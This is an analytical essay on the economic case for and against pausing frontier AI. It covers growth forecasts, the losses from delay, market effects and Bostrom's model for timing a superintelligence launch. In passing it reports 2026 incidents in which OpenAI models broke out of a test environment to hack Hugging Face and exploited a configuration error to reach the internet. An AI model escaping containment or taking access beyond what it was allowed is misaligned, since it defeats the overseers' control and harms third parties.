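# The economic case against pausing AI, weighed against uncertain catastrophic harms

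## What is the argument, and who makes it?

An AI pause is a halt to training or deploying AI systems above a chosen level of capability, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Some supporters of a pause fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others worry about smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks, and want time to build defenses.

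Opponents of a pause expect AI to speed up economic growth and medical research, and they object to giving up those gains for protection against disasters that may never happen. Supporters answer that a society can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Each position combines separate claims, and many people accept some of them and reject others.

### The two arguments

The argument against a pause runs as follows.

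1. AI will bring large benefits, and will bring them soon.
2. A pause would forfeit those benefits.
3. The harms that a pause might avert are improbable or speculative.
4. Improbable or speculative harms should count for less than concrete benefits.
5. So there should be no pause.

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also claim it could bring large benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has a commercial stake because he runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He also has a personal stake because his father died of a disease a few years before doctors found a cure for it. If AI does speed up medicine, a delay will mean that other people die of diseases that could have been cured in time, though nobody can identify those people in advance.

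Critics who doubt the harms often argue that people cannot foresee AI's effects. The 2023 letter called for developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) objected that this demands nearly perfect foresight, which humans lack. That is a reasonable objection to any pause that ends only when safety is proven. But poor foresight does not make the harms unlikely, and it presumably makes the benefits hard to predict too.

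Supporters of a pause argue from irreversibility.

1. Advanced AI could cause harms that nobody could ever reverse, extinction among them.
2. The chance of such harms is too large to ignore.
3. A pause would lower that chance.
4. Most of the benefits would still arrive after a pause, only later.
5. A loss that nobody can ever make good should outweigh a gain that people merely receive late.
6. So there should be a pause.

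Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count permanent dystopia as well as extinction among the catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. They also warn that if people wait for more advanced systems before acting, it may be too late, so on this view it is risky to demand firm evidence first.

Most of these premises are factual, even if nobody can settle them yet. They concern how large the benefits will be, how much of them a pause would forfeit, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether a pause would make it less likely. Two others are about values: that speculative harms deserve less weight than concrete benefits, and that an irreversible loss outweighs a late gain. The claim that the benefits would merely arrive late is a mixed case, since it may be true of an economy but is false for anyone who dies waiting. This is why the philosopher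 Nick Bostrom compares advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

### Weighing a likely gain against an unlikely loss

Economists usually compare such options by *expected value*: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, for example, has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000. For a pause, let C be the cost of delay (the benefits lost because the technology arrives later), L the loss in a catastrophe, and Δp the amount by which the pause lowers the probability of that catastrophe. The pause is worth its cost when

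Δp × L > C.

If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, a pause is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Supporters therefore do not need to think catastrophe is likely. Opponents can fairly reply that a pause may not lower the probability at all. If it only hands the lead to a less careful developer, the reduction in probability (Δp) is zero or negative, and the case for a pause fails however large the loss from catastrophe (L) is.

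The same calculation shows a weakness in the argument against a pause. Expected value already gives an improbable harm a small weight. Discounting the harm further counts its improbability twice, unless there is a separate reason to do so. One such reason may be that the evidence is so thin that the probability means very little.

The comparison depends on when the benefits and harms occur. *Discounting* means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones, at a fixed yearly rate. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $100 of benefit due in 24 years counts for about $49 today. At a higher rate, delay reduces the value of benefits more, and losses to distant generations count for less. Both effects favor opponents of a pause. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding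 a catastrophe for ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent.

All of this assumes numbers people can agree on. Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. Insurers can price fire insurance using records of past house fires, but no comparable records exist for superintelligence.

### What exactly would stop

The size of C depends on what stops, and people use the word "pause" for quite different policies.

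A halt to frontier training leaves existing models in use. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed enforcing one through hardware. One of them, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, describes the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that states would keep the economic benefits of the models they already have. But they would lose the improvement in later models. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observes that mainstream businesses adopt AI slowly and only a few can make full use of the most sophisticated models. The loss might therefore be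 modest at first, but it could become very large over ten years.

A halt to deployment is almost the reverse, since laboratories keep training models but don't release them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratories grow as fast as before. The public loses the use of new models while any danger inside the laboratory remains. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A ban on releases would not have prevented that, though it would probably do more against misuse by customers.

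Pacing means slowing frontier development by rule or agreement without halting it. Amodei favors checkpoints. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints under which, once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. The loss from pacing is the difference between very fast progress and somewhat slower progress, which Amodei expects would "still seem fast."

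The cost argument is strongest against an indefinite ban, because a ban that lasts would prevent AI's benefits rather than delay them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter was far too short, wrote in *Time* that "we need to shut it all down." Hardly anyone in government has taken up the idea, but Matthew Barnett, a critic of pausing, suggests in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that it could become mainstream. Demands for immediate, strict AI regulation were almost unheard of in the AI risk community before 2022 but soon became common, and he expects further advances in AI to bring more intense demands.

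### Pausing electricity in 1880

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett also argues against supporters of a pause who say they favor technology and growth but make an exception for AI. He points out that in simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labor raises the economy's growth rate by a factor of ten or more. AI would then be the source of nearly all innovation. He concludes that pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880, because electricity was nominally one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it.

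The comparison depends on the forecast that AI will substitute for labor across the economy, and on the length of the pause. A six-month pause in 1880 would have delayed electric light and motors by roughly six months, and only a long or permanent one would have caused anything like the economic loss the comparison suggests. One participant in the discussion of the essay doubted even the long-run loss, arguing that growth would rise above 5 percent a year with AI frozen at its 2027 level, as companies adapted it to robots. The reply in the thread was that a pause enforced by restricting chips would also slow the training of robots.

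One obvious difference is that nobody in 1880 had reason to fear that electricity would kill everyone. Barnett responds with a claim about values. He writes that a hunter-gatherer tribe could have seen agriculture as the end of its world, and would in an important sense have been right, since whole cultures perished, but the wider world went on. He thinks the world is likewise larger than the human species, and that AIs will be sapient beings whose future matters too. He predicts peaceful coexistence and says that violence by AIs would be a terrible tragedy, but his reply to the extinction worry still depends on counting the AIs' future as part of what survives. A reader who isn't consoled by that can accept everything he says about growth and still favor a pause.

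### From the open letter to the dispute of 2026

The 2023 letter did not produce a pause. Amodei now says the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he likens safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 offer rich evidence about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

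In July 2026, employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the industry to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, while noting that no formal agreement to slow down existed. OpenAI had just announced a two-week pause in parts of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, stayed on hold, while smaller-scale training continued.

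Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly expressed support, as NDTV reported in *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, an article mostly about the danger to investors. President Trump responded that "the only one that is happy about it is China," but Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, rejected the plan and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition."

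OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on October 1, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Resuming depended on a set of security repairs narrow enough for one company to complete in under two weeks.

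Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He cites AI's benefits, but he also argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI can be built safely, neither of which is part of the standard cost argument. He never treats catastrophe as too speculative to count. He asks for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes this limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could move on to its own successor without human intervention.

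Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and will make up part of the delay. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

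Critics who want more than pacing were not satisfied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious while it tried to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the one in the group's "AI 2040: Plan A." If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would help a great deal, while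 Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

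## What would a pause cost in money?

A pause could cost money in three ways. The economy could produce less in later years than it would have with better AI. Companies could cut their spending on data centers and chips while share prices fall, which might cause a recession long before the lack of better AI reduced output. And AI companies could lose sales and profits.

Adding up these losses, which people often quote together, counts some of the money twice. A company's share price is roughly what investors will pay today for its future profits. If AI companies lose $1 trillion in value because investors expect lower profits in the 2030s, a total that also includes the lower output of the 2030s counts much of that loss twice. Other losses are offset by gains elsewhere. When a laboratory stops training and its customers move to a rival, its shareholders lose money, but the rival's shareholders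 gain and the customers still have AI. The cost of delay (C in the inequality above) should include only the net loss to society, which is mainly lost output plus any damage from a slump.

### How much growth AI might bring

The output lost to a pause depends on how much growth AI would have added. Estimates range from less than 0.1 to almost 100 percentage points a year. For comparison, the US economy has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to the economist Charles Jones in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

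One of the lowest estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. His method limits the total gain to the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by how much it cuts their cost (*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, 2026). If AI affected 5 percent of all work and made that work 15 percent cheaper, output would rise by about 0.75 percent, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts Acemoglu's own result at around 0.07 percentage points a year of extra total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. He thinks most of the tasks AI could now take over are either worth little or ones it can't yet do reliably.

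The result depends heavily on the inputs. Aghion and Bunel started from estimates of the tasks GPT-4 could perform and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how many tasks firms could profitably automate and how fast they did it. Task-based estimates also suit AI that resembles today's, whereas a halt to training would stop systems that nobody has built yet. Acemoglu's low figure is compatible with those systems having large effects. In July 2026 he signed a statement that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time (covered in The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*).

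Some economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI because of "weak links," the steps in production that AI does not speed up. Suppose a product needs equal amounts of two kinds of work and AI takes over one of them. If all the workers move to the other kind, output doubles and then stops rising, however good the AI becomes at the work it already does. Jones notes that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which weak links limit the gain in output to about 4 percent by 2040, or roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. But Jones also thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate.

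Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth overall and under three scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance on average. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.5 percent under the rapid scenario. Superforecasters expected 4 percent under the rapid scenario, and the AI specialists expected 5.3 percent.

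Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Reweighting the economists' answers to match the group invited changed the results little, though it can't correct for everything that makes someone willing to spend that long on forecasts. The medians also don't reflect extreme answers, and some AI specialists forecast growth well above 10 percent. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. If that is right, impressive new models won't settle how much a pause would cost.

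Claims of 10 percent growth or more come mainly from people in or near the AI industry. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several. Amodei says AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" raises the possibility of 30 percent or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for an economy that doubles, which OODA Loop takes to mean growth of 100 percent a year. The theoretical argument for such rates is that AI able to do both production and research would produce more machines and better ideas, which would in turn produce more AI. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring explosive growth, but leaves such AI out of its own analysis of GDP.

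An Oxford researcher rejects Amodei's range in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, arguing that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the US economy, so even if AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by only 20 percent. That is a good argument against 15 percent growth year after year, but a 20 percent gain spread over ten years would still nearly double a growth rate of 2 percent.

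The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth within the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Moll lists five conditions for explosive growth: automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, people would have to keep buying whatever AI makes cheap, demand would have to absorb all the new output, AI would have to start improving itself through automated research, and there could be no major AI-related cyber incident that wrecks trust and investment. If time spent on security during a pause prevents such an incident, the growth this preserves would offset some of the cost of the delay.

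### The price of a year's delay

Suppose that AI would raise growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, and that a pause delays this by one year. An economy that produces 100 today would produce 103 next year without the pause and 102 with it. Growth is 3 percent in both cases after that, so output remains about 1 percent lower (102/103) in every later year. If AI would raise growth to 10 percent instead, output remains about 7 percent lower (102/110).

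More generally, if growth is *g* without AI's contribution and *h* with it, a delay of *n* years lowers all later output by

1 − ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*))ⁿ.

The table applies this to a one-year delay, starting from growth of 2 percent.

| Growth with AI | Where the figure comes from | Loss of output in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | Acemoglu's near-term estimate | 0.07% |
| 3% | The example above | 1.0% |
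| 3.5% | Karger and colleagues: economists, rapid AI progress | 1.4% |
| 5.3% | Karger and colleagues: AI specialists, rapid AI progress | 3.1% |
| 10% | Low end of Amodei's range | 7.3% |
| 15% | High end of Amodei's range | 11.3% |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 21.5% |
| 100% | Douglas | 49% |

In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, the loss in the first year would be $300 billion if AI raised growth to 3 percent and $2.4 trillion if it raised growth to 10 percent. Over 20 years, at a discount rate of 3 percent, the losses add up to about $6 trillion in the first case and $93 trillion in the second. These sums are enormous, but they result from people getting richer a little later. The country would reach any given level of output about four months late with 3 percent growth and about nine and a half months late with 10 percent growth.

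The assumption that the economy never catches up after a pause could be wrong in either direction. If researchers and chipmakers keep developing ideas and better hardware during the pause, growth afterwards may be faster than it would have been, and the gap in output will shrink. But rules introduced for the pause might remain after it ends. If they held annual growth to 8 percent instead of 10, output would be 17 percent lower after ten years, more than twice the loss from a one-year delay.

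Opponents of a pause can also use expected value, since it gives weight to unlikely gains as well as unlikely harms. A 10 percent chance that AI would bring growth of 30 percent adds about 2 percentage points to the expected loss, twice the loss in the 3 percent example. But growth like that requires AI that can replace people at nearly everything, which is also the kind of AI that people worried about extinction have in mind. Someone who dismisses the danger because AI will stay limited should take the cost of a pause from the top of the table.

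The largest gains also depend on the AI being safe. RAND, an American policy institute, compares a "Tool World," in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World," in which autonomous AI can replace workers completely. For the Agent World, RAND assumes that developers have solved safety and alignment, so it treats those figures as an upper bound on the economic benefits. Using them as the cost of a pause means assuming that the extra time for safety research was unnecessary.

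### Growth from the models that already exist

The calculation so far removes AI's whole contribution to growth for a year. A halt to frontier training would remove less, because companies could keep using existing models. Suppose again that AI would raise growth from 2 percent to 3 percent, and that existing models can supply half of that extra point. Growth during the pause is then 2.5 percent, and the lasting gap falls from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. If AI would have raised growth to 10 percent and existing models can supply only one point of the increase, the gap is still 6.4 percent.

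The AI Futures Project thinks that freezing AI at today's capabilities would still bring "an internet-scale transformation over 20 years," according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with its head, Daniel Kokotajlo. A columnist at Semafor likewise expects current capabilities to drive years of innovation and growth, though he adds that this will take more data centers and other infrastructure. A pause that applied only to training would still allow that construction. A ban on building data centers, or tight limits on all advanced chips, would also restrict the use of existing models.

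Slow adoption makes the claim more plausible. A former governor of India's central bank complains in Mint that AI can tackle famous problems in mathematics while his own bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. Companies like that bank have years of work to do with the models they can already buy. A halt to training might even help them, since it would free computing power and make existing models cheaper to run.

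Slow adoption reduces the cost of a pause if companies are so far behind that they would not have used next year's models until much later anyway. In that case, a one-year pause costs them almost nothing. But if every model takes three years to reach the average company, a one-year pause in 2027 delays the gains of 2030 by a year. The loss is as large as it would be with fast adoption, but it arrives later, when it is harder to trace to the pause.

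Even taken at face value, the claim has another problem. US growth stayed close to its 2 percent trend as the internet spread, so an internet-scale transformation could be very welcome and still leave growth near 2 percent. The AI Futures Project expects far more from better AI. In its "AI 2040: Plan A," developers keep improving AI until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s, then halt almost completely. According to Bayesian Investor, a blogger who reviews the scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, US output in it grows by more than 80 percent a year from 2033. His own guess is 30 to 60 percent. He also expects much slower growth under "Plan S," the project's alternative of an almost complete pause. Because Plan A's growth depends on continued improvements in AI, it can't show that freezing AI today would be cheap. On the project's own forecasts, a freeze that lasted into the 2030s would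 forfeit most of the potential growth.

Séb Krier, who works at an AI laboratory, objects to the economics of Plan A more broadly, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's reply, quotes him at length. He thinks the project moves far too quickly from AIs that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to deploy and able to fit into an organization. If he is right, existing models will also spread slowly and may add only modest growth each year. But the same obstacles would slow the spread of the models that a pause prevents, so a pause would cost less.

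The project replies that it has argued in detail for rapid adoption and that Krier does not engage with those arguments. In the discussion below the reply, one of its authors suspects that people who talk about real-world bottlenecks usually just expect less capable AI. The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests otherwise, because its experts disagreed about the economy even when they had the same very capable AI in mind. However, the survey's rapid scenario stops well short of the superintelligence the project expects, so the two sides may still be imagining different levels of AI capability.

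### Investment and share prices

A pause could hurt the economy much sooner through investment. AI-related investment probably accounted for half of the roughly 2 percent growth in US GDP over the past year, according to Bloomberg Economics estimates that NDTV published in September 2026. This counts money spent on building AI and excludes the benefits of using it. If AI investment stopped rising, growth would fall to around 1 percent, unless other spending took its place. If AI investment fell, growth would be lower still.

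Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will probably invest more than $1 trillion in 2027. A 30 percent cut would be $300 billion, or about 1 percent of US GDP, although part of that money would have gone abroad. This is as large as the first-year loss in the 3 percent example, but it need not last, because the economy recovers as the electricians and engineers who would have built data centers find other things to build.

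Share prices have risen with the investment. According to NDTV, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has gained nearly $33 trillion in value since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Twenty companies, most of them tied to AI, produced nearly three-quarters of the index's 93 percent gain.

Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) estimates that the S&P 500 would immediately fall 27.8 percent, a loss of $20 trillion, if an international agency strictly limited AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The index would still be down 17.6 percent a year later. The estimated immediate drop is 22.2 percent if existing models can provide most of AI's near-term value, and 31.2 percent if most of it requires training new frontier models.

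A four-year pause lowers the index only slightly more than a one-year pause, by 29.6 percent compared with 27.5 percent, so much of the drop has causes other than the delay itself. Investors in the model expect regulation to halve the pace of progress after the pause, and they briefly overreact to the news. Shares in companies outside AI fall by 12 percent and regain nearly all of it within a year.

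Bayesian Investor assumes that growth would climb to 30 percent a year by 2040 without a pause, and he calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary. His model implies that a pause would reduce the value of the AI sector by $840 trillion, which is impossible to take literally because the entire S&P 500 is worth $72 trillion in the model before the pause. His work is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for estimating the size of any particular loss.

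The Korea Times article warns that a crash would hit retirement savings and consumer confidence and could set off a recession, but it also predicts that the AI bubble will burst even without a pause. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in August that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, could fall by as much as 50 percent if AI spending does not pay off. A pause is responsible only for the losses it adds or brings forward. If some planned data centers would never have earned back their cost, stopping them early would save money.

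### Losses to AI companies, and the pauses of 2026

The AI Futures Project admits that Plan A would dramatically cut AI companies' profits in the short run, partly because it slows progress and partly because it makes laboratories publish their research. The profits lost through publication are not all lost to society, because a laboratory whose rivals can copy its methods has to charge less, and its customers gain much of what it loses. Krier replies that compulsory disclosure weakens the incentive to invent. The project agrees, and counts this as an advantage because it wants slower algorithmic progress. For someone who wants growth, however, the missing inventions are a loss.

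Society can also lose more from a pause than AI companies do. Suppose a business would pay $100 for access to a new model that saves it $1,000. If a pause prevents the model, the laboratory loses at most $100 and the business loses the other $900. The laboratory's accounts would leave out that $900, as well as any harm to patients for whom a new drug came too late.

The laboratories' own pauses in 2026 had some visible private costs. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it was concentrating on safety. OpenAI has to wait for the money, but its customers lose nothing directly. Anthony Saglimbene of the financial firm Ameriprise called the delay "the warning shot" and feared a much worse reaction if Anthropic postponed its own share sale.

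The pauses' effect on the market is harder to determine. By the second half of September, an index of semiconductor shares was 19 percent below its June 22 peak, and NDTV reports that the debate over slowing down had helped end a tentative recovery. But the Nasdaq 100 had already lost 11 percent between early June and July 29, before OpenAI announced its first training pause. Interest rates were also rising, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had recently passed 5 percent for the first time since 2007.

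The formula for delay gives a rough upper limit on the output lost in OpenAI's 11-day pause. Suppose the whole industry had stopped for those 11 days, AI's contribution to growth had stopped too, and nobody had caught up afterward. Later US output would be about 0.03 percent lower if AI would otherwise have raised growth to 3 percent, and about 0.2 percent lower if it would have raised growth to 10 percent. The real loss must be well below that, because only OpenAI stopped, and only for its most capable models, while its rivals kept training.

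## How many lives would delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, delaying it would lead to more deaths as well as financial losses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long the world should wait before launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if all that counts is how long and how well people alive today will live. This is a *person-affecting view*, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist or will exist whatever we decide. He leaves aside the *impersonal view*, which also counts the lives of people who might never exist.

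About 170,000 people die each day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would result in a little over 8 billion. By this rough calculation, which counts only deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the threshold falls to about 0.075 points.

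Most of the deaths caused by a pause would come after it ended. If a one-year pause in 2027 delayed a cure for cancer from 2035 to 2036, people would die of cancer in 2035 who would otherwise have been cured, and many of them feel healthy today.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it will bring many more years in better health. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom finds that misleading, because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas everyone alive today is going to die of something.

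His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and keep it there. In rich countries about 0.07 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At that rate a person would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

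(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent.

This result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If better lives made a year after the launch worth twice as much as a year now, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent for 1,400 years and 66.7 percent for 60.

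A launch at 97 percent risk raises life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but only by giving each person a 3 percent chance of living for many centuries and a 97 percent chance of dying immediately. Life expectancy is an average, and few people would want to maximize it regardless of the risk.

### How long to wait

The world could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk that a launch would kill everyone is *p* today and falls by a steady percentage each year, at rate λ, while people go on dying of other causes. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. An average of 40 remaining years of life gives *m*₀ = 1/40 = 0.025, and an average of 1,400 years gives *m*₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.

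Each year of waiting has three effects on a person's prospects:

- The person may die before the launch. The chance of this is *m*₀, and it forfeits the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years that a launch now would bring on average.
- The launch becomes safer. The risk falls by λ*p*, and a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years.
- The person lives through the year of waiting, which adds one year.

Waiting stops paying when the loss equals the gains:

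*m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ = λ*p*/*m*₁ + 1.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + λ).

Bostrom reaches the same rule by another route in his Appendix A. He writes a person's expected remaining years as a function of the launch date *t*, where *p*₀ is the risk at the start:

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−λ*t*))/*m*₁.

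The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The other is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the long life that follows. The total is highest at

*t*\* = (1/λ) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + λ)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and the risk remaining at that date, *p*₀e^(−λ*t*\*), works out to exactly *p*\*.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then λ = −ln(0.9) = 0.105, and *p*\* = 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6 percent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. About 21 percent of the people alive today die in the meantime, but a person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50 to 64 percent, and life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910. Waiting 30 years would reduce the risk to 2 percent, but by then more than half of today's population would be dead. Life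 expectancy would be about 670 years, lower than with an immediate launch.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives the figure of 9.4 years, and the waiting times below come from that paper. Each column is for a different initial level of risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
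| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The original also has a column for 95 percent. Its entry for a 1 percent yearly fall is 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4, so this looks like a copying error.)

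The best wait is short if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also if it is very slow, because people die during the delay for little gain in safety. At a starting risk of 50 percent, someone who believes that safety research achieves nothing should launch immediately, while someone who believes it achieves a lot should wait. A person who is pessimistic about safety research should favor a long delay only if the starting risk is extremely high.

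The model overestimates how many people would die during the wait. Its death rate of 2.5 percent means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, but most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die in the next ten. If the deaths of people now alive were instead spread evenly over the next 80 years, the average person would still have 40 years left, but only 1.25 percent would die in the first year. In the example above, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to 13.6, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 percent to about 12 percent. The real death rate is even lower at first, so the best wait is probably longer than the table shows.

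### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as a year now. Bostrom next adds a discount rate ρ, which here reflects only a preference for sooner over later, since the model already includes the chance of dying. The launch rule becomes

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + λ).

If future years of life are discounted at 3 percent a year, the best wait in the example rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. Discounting usually counts against delay, but here it favors it, because most of the benefit is centuries away even if the launch happens today. At 3 percent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch therefore offers less than twice what it puts at risk, instead of 35 times as much. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and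 never launching drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure holds only if a year of life in the year 3000 matters as much as next year.

The effect of discounting reverses, shortening the best wait, if superintelligence also makes life much better, because the better years could start right after the launch. If life afterward is twice as good, the best wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years at 3 percent. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait in the example would still be about 3.6 years, since nobody can enjoy that life unless the launch succeeds.

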